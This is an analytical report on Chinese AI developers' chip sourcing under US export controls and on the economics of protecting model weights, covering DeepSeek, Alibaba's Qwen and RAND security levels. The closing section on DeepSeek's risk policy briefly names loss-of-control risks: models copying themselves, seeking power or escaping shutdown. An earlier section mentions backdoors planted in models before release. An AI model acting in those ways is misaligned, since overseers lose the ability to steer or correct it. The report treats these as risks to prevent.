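A Chinese developer may store training data and unreleased checkpoints on machines it doesn't own, and it has to stop outsiders from copying or altering these files. It may also want to hide which chips it uses and how it got them, because US law restricts the best ones. Hiding this can make the files harder to protect. For example, a company that rents servers under another firm's name can't easily question the owner about security.

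### What disclosure could cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which American chips need an export licence. Nvidia's H100, from its Hopper generation, has needed one for China since 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800, with slower connections between chips, to keep selling to Chinese customers, but BIS extended the licence requirement to that chip in late 2023. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, is also restricted.

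A developer caught using restricted chips could lose its supply. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation by US officials, in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). BIS can also put a developer on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025.

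Prosecution is probably a greater threat to suppliers than to developers, because US and allied police can reach suppliers more easily. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Singapore has accused the head of Aperia, an Nvidia partner, of running a smuggling operation, and he has pleaded not guilty. A developer with no staff abroad may never face a court, but its suppliers may drop it if they fear arrest.

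Partners can also reveal an arrangement. Grunewald cites a Bloomberg report on Chinese financing filings, which describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers belonged to a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

### The allegations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek has published unusually exact figures for V3, which took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours to train: 2.664 million for the first stage, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for the final stage. DeepSeek said the $5.6 million cost excluded earlier research and experiments. In material published with R1's paper in *Nature* in September 2025, it said it also owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them for early work on smaller models. When Nvidia introduced the H800 and the A100, it could sell both to China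 without a licence.

Most of DeepSeek's early critics thought it had far more chips than it had described. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC, without offering evidence, that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. The research firm SemiAnalysis soon estimated a similar total, but for a mix of Hopper chips, many of them models Nvidia had made for China. Even if that estimate is right, it doesn't contradict the V3 report, which counts only the chips used for one training run.

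In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Its sources said smugglers set up the servers in data centres in permitted countries, waited for inspectors to approve them, then took them apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers" and called the idea far-fetched.

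In February 2026 another US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, and would try to remove technical traces of them. The official did not explain how the government got this information. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters and has never publicly answered the Blackwell claims in detail.

### Evidence in the weights

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* showed that published weights can reveal a good deal about the chips used to produce them. Until then, it was reasonable to think they revealed almost nothing. The paper's author, Will DePue, used to work at OpenAI, according to PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026).

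A model's weights start as random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. When a graphics chip generates the numbers, their order also depends on how many processor cores it has. The H800 has 132 cores, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training changes the weights but leaves faint traces of their initial values. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced those traces.

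With so many attempts, some combinations will match by luck. DePue expected the best chance match to reach about 8 sigma, where sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation. For the six Chinese models that matched Blackwell, the strongest evidence ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

V3 matched Hopper, consistent with DeepSeek's own report. V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300. The newest Qwen models DePue could read matched Hopper. For V4-Flash, he also confirmed the result on a real Blackwell chip and ruled out the only alternative he had found, specially configured AMD hardware that is also restricted.

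This is strong evidence that DeepSeek, or someone working for it, generated V4's initial weights on Blackwell chips, and somewhat weaker evidence that the model was trained on them. Generating initial weights takes very little time and could be done on a different machine, though few developers would have a reason to use separate machines. Unemployment Labs notes that the method can't establish where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. DeepSeek could have rented them abroad, which was generally legal at the time.

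Publishing weights can expose a compute arrangement that the developer wanted to keep private. It is too late for DeepSeek to prevent this with V4, but it could probably do so with its next model by generating the initial weights on a CPU, which would take almost no extra effort.

### Evidence in technical reports

A detailed report gives investigators more to work with, because they can put its figures into the usual estimate of training computation:

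training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in total. V4-Pro used 49 billion for each of 33 trillion tokens, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Training V3 took 57 days on 2,048 H800s, so at the same efficiency V4-Pro would have taken about 168 days on those machines. Anyone who learned that DeepSeek finished much sooner could infer that it used more or better chips.

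Unemployment Labs used this kind of arithmetic to estimate that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months. The plausible range was 750 to 6,000 chips, because outsiders must guess how long the run lasted and how efficiently the chips worked. Engineering details can narrow such guesses. The V3 report explains that DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 cores for communication. That detail is useful to other engineers, but it would also have identified the chip as a Hopper if DeepSeek hadn't already named it.

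Publishing details can also help a developer. For V3, the arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed, so the report supports DeepSeek's account of that run. A developer with lawful chips has good reason to publish such figures, whereas one with restricted chips may prefer to omit them. But an omission alone proves little, because public data on which hardware trained which models is scarce, as Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes.

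DeepSeek has been more open about Chinese chips. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, reports that DeepSeek released DeepInfer, its code for running models on Huawei's Ascend chips, in early December to help other teams use domestic hardware. The release shows how DeepSeek runs a finished model but not which chips trained it. Running a model is easier than training one, and in June, Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

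That may change with DeepSeek's next-generation model, V5, which the company reportedly plans to train on Huawei Ascend chips. The Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily learned of the plan from several industry sources, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026) reports that DeepSeek is targeting the Ascend 950 and a 2027 training date in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. If the plan works, DeepSeek will have less to hide about Nvidia hardware. Disclosing its use of Huawei chips would still carry some risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could break US export rules, but the warning matters much less to a company that works mainly in China.

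### US terms for selling chips to China

American companies can apply to sell China chips up to the H200, the most powerful Hopper chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced a presumption of refusal with a case-by-case decision for these chips. The presumption still applies to more powerful chips such as Blackwell. For each product, the total processing power exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers.

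Before export, an American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the seller stated. The seller must also give BIS information and promises from the buyer:

| Subject | What the buyer must do |
|---|---|
| Military use | Keep military and other prohibited users off the chips, including by remote access |
| Remote customers | Screen them, and list any from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran |
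| Physical security | Describe how it protects the site |
| Weights, if the buyer rents out the chips | Ensure that neither it nor its cloud customers pass weights trained on them to an undisclosed end user without BIS's approval |

The condition about weights could cause trouble for a developer that publishes its models. If Moonshot rented licensed H200s from a Chinese cloud company, trained a model and put the weights online, it would arguably have passed those weights to millions of undisclosed people. But "end user" in an export licence normally means someone who uses the chips, which most downloaders never will. The rule does not mention publication. The condition does not appear to bind a developer that buys H200s only for its own use.

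None of these terms sets a minimum standard for protecting weights from theft. The seller must describe the site's guards and locks, but the rule does not specify how good they must be, and the laboratory tests the chips, not the buyer. Checks may also have been hurried. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November.

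BIS does not seem to have changed the H200 terms since January, but it has changed the rules for machines outside China. BIS (2026) stated on 31 May that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips will go. But a Chinese company could still rent chips from a foreign owner.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, BIS has required a licence to export chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Exporters also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that data centres must check who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

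EconoTimes reports that, without BIS's approval, covered use may not exceed 12 million units of "total processing performance" (BIS's measure of chip speed) at one site or across linked sites. An H200 scores about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so the cap is roughly 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Training V4-Pro on 330 B200s would take well over a year if the estimate above is right. A Chinese developer could still fine-tune a model abroad under the cap, but would struggle to train a new flagship model there.

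### Who could copy the files

Encrypting a hard drive protects the weights while the drive is idle, but the machine has to decrypt them to train or run a model. An administrator with full control of the machine can then usually read them from its memory. The security of the weights therefore depends as much on the *host*, the company that operates the machines, as on the developer's own staff. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not disclosed who has such access, so the table below is based on how data centres normally work.

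| Location | Who could copy a checkpoint or training data | What makes protection harder |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own cluster | Its administrators, visiting repair technicians and, if it rents the building, site staff | The developer has to provide all the security itself |
| Alibaba's own cloud | Qwen engineers and Alibaba Cloud administrators | Many employees, and outside customers on the same cloud |
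| A rented cloud in China | The developer's staff, the host's administrators and possibly the owner of the machines | The developer depends on a contract and may not know everyone involved |
| A foreign data centre | The same people, plus local authorities who can search or seize the machines | Foreign courts, US investigators and the movement of data across borders |

DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster. This arrangement is the simplest to protect because no other company needs access to the software, but it still requires good security staff. Alibaba has a large cloud business with years of experience in keeping customers' files separate, so Qwen may be safer on a shared cloud than a small developer's model would be on that developer's own machines. The Chinese authorities could probably demand files in any of the first three cases.

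A developer can reduce how much it has to trust the host by using *confidential computing*, in which the chip keeps data in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support this feature, though it can slow some work. Confidential computing doesn't stop the developer's own employees from copying files. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has said whether it uses the feature for training.

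Publishing a model doesn't reduce the host's access to the developer's other files, such as the training data and the next model's checkpoints. A dishonest host could also tamper with a model before its release, and comparing checksums won't detect tampering during training.

### Training abroad

In the best-known case of training abroad, four engineers from an unnamed Chinese company flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in their suitcases, The Wall Street Journal reported that June. The drives held about 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video. By the rough estimate in the previous section, that is more than half as much data as all of V4-Pro's training text. Uploading it at 100 megabits per second would have taken about 74 days.

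The company had rented about 300 servers at a Malaysian data centre. If each server held the usual eight chips, the company had about 2,400 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. The engineers spread the drives across four suitcases to reduce the chance that customs officers would stop them. The team planned to bring the finished model's weights home.

During the trip, someone could have stolen a suitcase or copied a drive at the border, although good encryption would have made either theft useless. Encryption would have protected the data less once the engineers loaded it onto the rented servers. The company also had to make sure the host erased everything when the lease ended.

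Larger developers also used foreign machines. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia, mostly in data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. It described DeepSeek as an exception that trained in China, using Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the US bans. Developers still fine-tuned models for Chinese customers in China because a rule barred them from taking personal data out of the country. That rule keeps some of the most sensitive records away from foreign hosts, but not the weights or most of the training data.

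Alibaba was among the Chinese customers that rented Nvidia servers from Megaspeed in Southeast Asia. Grunewald reports that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, which may have given Alibaba more influence than an ordinary tenant. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in an audit in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Tenants have reason to ask where their files are if the manufacturer has trouble finding their host's servers.

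The new US rule may force some of those tenants to move. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, and any that don't get one may have to cut back that work. AsiaOne reports that China's October draft export rules would simplify licensing for companies that run their own computing centres abroad. Those centres would still need US permission for Nvidia chips. A developer leaving in a hurry would have to copy its checkpoints and data to new machines and rely on the old host to erase every copy left behind.

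## The case for spending less on weight security

A company that gives its weights away has little reason to pay for guarding them. If DeepSeek and Alibaba spend less on weight security than American developers do, they may simply be putting the money where it does more good, such as into chips and researchers. Anyone who defends low spending on these grounds has to believe four things:

- These developers do spend less on weight security.
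- The theft of weights due for publication costs them little.
- They can guard their remaining secrets separately, and more cheaply.
- They bear most of the loss from a theft themselves.

The claim about weights due for publication is well supported. Nobody outside the companies can check the claim about spending. The claims about separate protection and about who bears the loss are only partly true.

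### What outsiders know about spending

No figure is known for what DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other Chinese developer spends on weight security, and the American figures needed for a comparison are missing too. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, said in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it could not assess what companies invest in protecting weights because they rarely disclose it.

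The index grades nine companies on safety, but information security is not one of its six areas, which cover topics such as tests for dangerous abilities, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling future systems. In July 2026 DeepSeek received an F, and Alibaba and Z.ai each received a D-. The highest grade was Anthropic's C+. Publishing weights doesn't explain the grades well, since xAI, which mainly sells access to its models, also failed. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not return the institute's survey, which may explain some of the low marks.

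DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have signed commitments from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies should encrypt operational data, control access to it, deal promptly with data poisoning and regularly test their own infrastructure by attacking it. The commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul are more specific about weights and include robust security controls on unreleased ones.

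In its risk policy of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek promised to protect its models and the infrastructure behind them against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of the models' parameters, according to Cheng Qian (程茜, 2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that members of the security team sit on the ethics committee that oversees the policy. This is the clearest public sign that DeepSeek takes weight theft seriously, but the promise does not include a budget or indicate which attackers the company expects to stop.

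Companies that sell shares to the public have to explain how they will use the money, but the listing documents of Zhipu and MiniMax are not known to give a figure for weight security. When Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, it planned to put 70% of the proceeds, about HK$2.9 billion, into research and development on its models, according to China Daily (2026). It divided the rest equally between its platform for selling model access, partnerships and investments, and working capital. MiniMax listed a day later and also set aside most of its proceeds for research and development. Both companies may still spend a fair amount on weight security, since security salaries and software could fall under any of these headings and few companies report them separately.

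Even an exact figure for the Qwen team's security spending would be hard to interpret. Alibaba has a large corporate security organisation that protects its online shops and cloud customers, and the Future of Life Institute describes Alibaba's AI safety work as divided between the Qwen team and the company's security team. The Qwen team could therefore spend very little of its own budget on security and still be better protected than a start-up that spends a lot.

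The best-known evidence about DeepSeek's security is a database it left open to the internet, which the cloud-security company Wiz found in January 2025. The database contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Fortune covered the discovery in Nolan (2025), *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*.

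Finding the exposed DeepSeek database took no special skill. According to InfoQ (2025), it was reachable without a password at two public DeepSeek addresses, and the researcher Gal Nagli found it through a routine check of which services DeepSeek had exposed. Anyone who connected could take full control of it. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it, but it is unclear whether anyone else had accessed it before then. An expert quoted by Communications of the ACM said the possible intruders ranged from unsophisticated hobbyists to highly organised groups.

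This mistake is evidence of weak general security at DeepSeek at the time, but it doesn't show how well the company protected its weights. The database held logs, R1's weights were already public, and nobody has reported finding unreleased weights there. Companies with far bigger security budgets make similar mistakes. In 2023, the security company that found DeepSeek's database also found that Microsoft's AI staff had exposed 38 terabytes of internal data through a badly configured sharing link. DeepSeek has also had almost two years to improve its security.

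DeepSeek plausibly spends less on weight security than OpenAI or Anthropic, because it is smaller and publishes its main models. But this is an inference from its size and incentives, and it is much weaker for Alibaba, which has a big security department and keeps its flagship model closed.

### How much protection is worth buying

The standard model of this choice comes from two professors at the University of Maryland, Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). A company chooses how much to spend on security, z, to make the following total as small as possible:

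S(z) × L + z

L is the company's loss if a theft occurs, and S(z) is the chance of a theft after the company has spent z on security. Each extra dollar lowers that chance by less than the one before, so the company should stop spending when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar.

Consider again the developer whose exclusive access to a model is worth $1 million a day for 180 days. Suppose the chance of theft is 10% if it buys no extra security, and every $1 million it spends halves that chance. If it will publish the weights on day 10, a theft costs it at most $10 million, so its expected loss is $1 million. Spending $1 million to halve that loss would save only $500,000, so the developer should buy no extra security. If it will never publish, its expected loss is $18 million. The first $1 million of security then saves $9 million, and the developer should spend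 about $3.6 million in total, which lowers the chance of theft to 0.8%.

In the second case the developer spends about 20% of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of S, the best amount is never more than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. It is easiest to see why when every extra dollar cuts the remaining chance of theft by the same proportion, k, as in the example. If E is the expected loss without extra security, the best amount to spend is

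z = ln(kE) / k

provided that kE is greater than 1. Otherwise the best amount is zero. Dividing by E gives the share of the expected loss that the company should spend, ln(kE) / kE. This share is zero when kE is 1, rises to 1/e when kE is about 2.72, and then falls again. Security that hardly works is not worth buying, and if security works extremely well, the company needs only a little of it. The company spends the largest share when security is moderately effective.

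The table applies the 37% ceiling to the example developer. The middle row is the earlier case, in which the developer is 90% sure it will publish on day 10 and will never publish if it doesn't do so then.

| Plan for the weights | Largest loss from theft | Expected loss at a 10% chance | Most it should spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish on day 10 | $10 million | $1 million | About $0.37 million |
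| Probably publish on day 10 | $27 million | $2.7 million | About $1 million |
| Never publish | $180 million | $18 million | About $6.6 million |

Using the same 10% for every row probably overstates the value of security for the developer that publishes early, because thieves have less time to strike. If 10% is the chance of theft over the whole 180 days, and theft is equally likely on any day, the chance over the first ten days is about 0.6%, and the ceiling drops to roughly $21,000. Thieves could also strike before launch. Including 30 days before launch raises the chance to 2.3% and the ceiling to about $85,000, which would hardly pay for one good security engineer. So a developer that is sure of publishing soon can sensibly spend very little on protecting those weights.

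The dollar amounts are only illustrations, since nobody has good data on how often weights are stolen, so the comparison between the rows is more useful. A developer that changes its mind about publishing can move from the first row to the last without changing the model, and Alibaba has moved between open and closed flagships within three months.

### Where the 37% ceiling fails

The ceiling depends on how the chance of theft responds to spending. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes later proofs by the mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov that extend the result to many more forms of this relationship. But the result does not hold for every form. Other researchers have constructed a case that meets the original conditions and where the best amount to spend is up to 50% of the expected loss. Under slightly looser conditions, it can come close to 100%.

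A simple example of the looser kind is a measure that works only when it is complete. Suppose a company's expected loss is $1 million, full protection costs $900,000 and removes the risk, and anything cheaper does nothing. The company should then spend 90% of its expected loss. Weight security may work a little like this. Encrypting the stored weights achieves little if 200 engineers can still copy the decrypted file, and restricting the engineers achieves little if the machines' owner can read the weights from memory.

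Maryland Smith Research (2026) notes that the model is also static, although companies can update its inputs as they learn more. The developer decides once how much to spend on protecting one set of information over one period. The model also treats the threat as fixed, whereas real thieves look for valuable and poorly guarded targets. Launching Qwen4-Max as a closed model may therefore have raised both the chance of an attack and the loss from a successful one. Finally, the basic model assumes that the company cares only about its average loss. A company that could not survive its worst loss should spend more than the formula suggests, just as people buy insurance even though it costs more than the average claim.

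Gordon and Loeb also found that a company should not always spend the most on its most vulnerable information, because that information may be too expensive to make safe. This could apply to a checkpoint on machines rented from a provider the developer does not fully trust. It may be cheaper to move the checkpoint, or never to put it there, than to protect it.

### Guarding the other secrets separately

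A developer that publishes its models saves money overall only if it can protect its unreleased checkpoints, training data and code without also paying to protect everything else.

Publishing a model's weights makes it cheaper to secure the machines that answer users' questions. A developer has to copy a hosted model's weights to all of these machines, and a company with a closed flagship has to guard every one. If the machines run only published models, an intruder who copies the weights gains nothing. DeepSeek could in principle keep its unreleased checkpoints on a smaller training cluster, with fewer people allowed in and a strict limit on outgoing data. Alibaba cannot save money this way with Qwen4-Max, because it has to keep the secret weights on machines that serve customers.

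A 2023 breach at OpenAI offers some evidence that separating systems can protect weights even when know-how is stolen. Early that year, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions, The New York Times reported in 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

The main objection is that a developer's secrets share clusters, accounts and staff. A training cluster needs the data, the code and the latest checkpoint at the same time, and its administrators can usually reach all three. An engineer may use the same laptop and login to prepare an open release and to work on its successor. Someone who steals that login may not know in advance which files it opens, and would probably take whatever looked useful.

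The exposed DeepSeek database shows how a minor system can lead to more important ones. It was a log database, but it contained secret keys, and InfoQ reports that an attacker could have used it to gain greater access to other parts of DeepSeek's systems. A company guarding only its most valuable secrets would probably not prioritize such a database. Nobody has shown that the access would have extended to training machines, so this is only a partial example.

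The table lists some common security measures and whether a developer that publishes all its finished models would still need them.

| Measure | What it protects | Still needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security keys for staff logins | Everything the staff can reach | Yes |
| Quick repair of software flaws, and monitoring for intruders | Every connected system | Yes |
| Records of who copies which files | Checkpoints, data and code | Yes |
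| Limits on data leaving the training cluster | Checkpoints and large data sets | Yes, for unreleased models and data |
| A second person's approval for changes to code and releases | The integrity of the model | Yes |
| Confidential computing on machines that serve users | Weights in use and users' chats | Only for the chats |
| Strict limits on how many copies of the finished weights exist | The finished weights | Only until release |

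A developer that publishes its weights still needs most of the measures, but it can drop or relax the few that protect only finished weights. Those few are also some of the most awkward to run. Publishing therefore saves something, but much less than the fall in the value of the weights would suggest.

The earlier arithmetic also changes when the weights share systems with the training recipe and data. Suppose that losing the recipe and data would cost the developer another $40 million, and that a single intrusion would expose them along with the weights. With the same 10% chance, the spending ceiling rises from $0.37 million to about $1.8 million for the developer that publishes on day 10, and from $6.6 million to about $8.1 million for the developer that never publishes. The developer that never publishes could previously justify spending up to 18 times as much as the other, but can now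 justify only about four and a half times as much.

A developer can reduce the overlap by building separate clusters and giving staff separate accounts, but that costs money and slows research. For a small company, it may be cheaper to protect everything fairly well. The overlap also means that low spending labelled "weight security" would not prove that weights are easy to steal, because a company that protects its users' chats properly has already paid for many of the same measures.

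### Who bears the loss

The Gordon-Loeb formula includes only the company's own losses. Suppose a thief takes the weights of a model with strong hacking skills shortly before release and uses them to do $100 million of damage to hospitals and banks, while the developer loses $10 million. If the chance of this happening is 10%, the total expected loss is $11 million, and the formula's ceiling on security spending is about $4 million. A developer that ignored everyone else's losses would spend at most $0.37 million. Spending that little would be rational for the developer but inadequate from the hospitals' point of view.

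Victims of an attack that used a stolen checkpoint would have trouble proving that it did, let alone making the developer pay. This problem is small for most models that a developer is about to publish, and larger for dangerous withheld models and checkpoints saved before safety training.

Outsiders bear even more of the loss when an intruder alters a model before release. If DeepSeek published a model with a backdoor, it would suffer some embarrassment and might lose customers. Companies that had built the model into their products would have to find and replace every copy and repair whatever damage the intruder had done through the backdoor. Low spending on preventing tampering is therefore the hardest to defend, even for a company that plans to give everything away.

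The Chinese state also has interests beyond a company's finances. A foreign intelligence service that obtained an unreleased Chinese model could learn how capable it is or use it to look for flaws in Chinese software. The reported travel limits on AI staff suggest that officials worry about losing know-how, and some officials have discussed treating theft of AI technology as a national security offence. But the state may also want Chinese models to spread quickly abroad, and a theft shortly before publication would barely interfere with that. It is unclear whether officials have asked DeepSeek or Alibaba to spend more on weight security.

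### DeepSeek's new investors

Until 2026 DeepSeek had no outside shareholders, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, could weigh the cost of security mostly against his own losses. Company records in November showed 31 new partners in the platform used for DeepSeek's second funding round, including Tencent, the battery maker CATL, China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Yicai notes that DeepSeek had not revealed details of the round but, citing media reports, puts the total at 105.5 billion yuan and the share from state-owned investors at 27%. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* also describes some of the investors as among China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

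DeepSeek's second-round investors share its losses but have little say in how it prevents them. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that they own 17.265% of the company through a platform that gives them no voting rights. If a theft reduced DeepSeek's value by $180 million, they would bear about $31 million of the loss. First-round investors accepted similar terms in June, except for the national AI fund, whose roughly 980 million yuan did not go into a partnership managed by Liang.

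The investors probably did not check DeepSeek's security very closely either. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (Yang Xiaoxiao 杨小小, 2026) reports that they received little information about the company, and that those who asked for better terms were mostly told the terms were not negotiable. This secrecy may have protected DeepSeek's technology. Tencent invested about 10 billion yuan in the round and also develops the rival Hy4 model, so DeepSeek had good reason to show Tencent little.

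Liang still has a great deal of his own money at stake. He put about 20 billion yuan into the first round, 郑 reports, and he controls the company that manages the investors' platform. He therefore bears a large part of DeepSeek's commercial losses, which supports the case for trusting his judgment about them when he decides how much to spend on security. This argument does not cover losses to hospitals, software users or the state.

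The new money also makes a lack of funds a less plausible explanation for weak security. The $6.6 million ceiling in the example is about 0.04% of what DeepSeek raised in the second round. Hiring good security staff and changing how researchers work may be harder than finding the money. DeepSeek is reportedly preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, and Yicai cites market reports that it plans to file a prospectus by the end of 2026. The prospectus could contain the first useful figures on DeepSeek's security, although Zhipu's listing gives little reason to expect a separate figure for weights.

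### How much security each asset needs

A developer also has to decide which thieves it is trying to stop. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, defined by the kind of attacker that a system could probably keep from stealing weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources behind the attack |
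|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

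These levels describe protection against particular attackers, not amounts of spending. The database that Wiz found fell short of SL1, because an amateur could have opened it for free. A company is unlikely to need SL5 for a model it will publish in ten days. A commercial rival has no reason to spend $10 million on an attack if exclusive use of the weights for those ten days is worth no more than that. A state might still attack if it wanted the model for something other than profit.

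RAND designed the scale for weights, but it is also a convenient way to compare a developer's other secrets. The levels below are rough judgments based on who would want each asset and how much damage they could do with it.

| Asset | Plausible level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | None for secrecy | Anyone can download them |
| Ordinary weights a few days before release | SL2 | Little commercial value remains |
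| Unfinished checkpoints of a model due for publication | SL2 | They are large and hard to use, and will soon be out of date |
| A withheld flagship such as Qwen4-Max | SL3, or SL4 if states are likely to target it | Rivals could use it for months, and staff could leak it |
| Checkpoints with dangerous abilities that the public version lacks | SL3 or SL4 | Criminals and states could both use them |
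| Training code, settings and written know-how | SL3 | Employees are the most likely source of a leak, although no level protects what they remember |
| Purchased data and reinforcement-learning environments | SL2 or SL3 | Rivals could use them at once |
| Details of compute arrangements | SL2 | Hiding them from American intelligence would take at least SL4, and suppliers or published weights may reveal them anyway |
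| Users' chats and files | SL3 | Criminals could use them for fraud or blackmail |
| Signing keys and the systems that prepare a release | SL3, or SL4 for widely used models | An intruder could harm everyone who downloads the model |

The Future of Life Institute describes how Google DeepMind applied the same scale to its own models. The company recommends slightly more than SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. Google DeepMind adopted RAND's security goals but not its detailed list of measures. The recommended levels depend on a model's capabilities, not its revenue, so they would rise as models improve even if the developer planned to publish soon.

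The assets share systems, so the one that needs the most security tends to set the level for the rest. DeepSeek could leave its published weights unguarded, but if its training code and release systems need SL3, so do most of the machines and accounts connected to them. Alibaba has a stronger reason to aim for SL4, at least around Qwen4-Max. A developer that saves money by staying at SL2 cannot count on reaching SL4 quickly if it later decides to withhold a model.

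## Company policies and state rules that could keep weights private

DeepSeek has published its main models so far, but in December 2026 it first described the conditions under which it would keep one private. Seven weeks earlier, the Chinese government had published draft export rules that would cover some very large models. Such a policy or the export rules could leave a developer having to protect a model it had planned to release, though no developer is known to have withheld one for either reason.

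### How DeepSeek decides what to publish

DeepSeek put a 12-page summary of its risk policy on its website on 3 December. The policy covers hosted access and open weights, and DeepSeek assesses the risks of each separately because people who download the weights don't get the filters that run on its servers. A model could therefore be safe enough to offer through the API but too dangerous to publish. ChinaTechNews describes two approvals, whereas 刘 and other Chinese reporters mention only separate assessments. Under either description, DeepSeek could launch a model on its website and hold back the weights.

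DeepSeek looks for four kinds of risk:

| Area | What DeepSeek wants to prevent |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | A model carrying out attacks on a large scale |
| Chemical and biological harm | A model making it easier to design, obtain, spread or use a weapon |
| Harmful manipulation | A model persuading or deceiving large groups of people, or a few very influential ones |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to steer, change or shut down a model, for example because it copies itself or seeks power |

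In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. Evidence that a model can deceive people but rarely does is less reassuring when its weights are open, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to behave differently.

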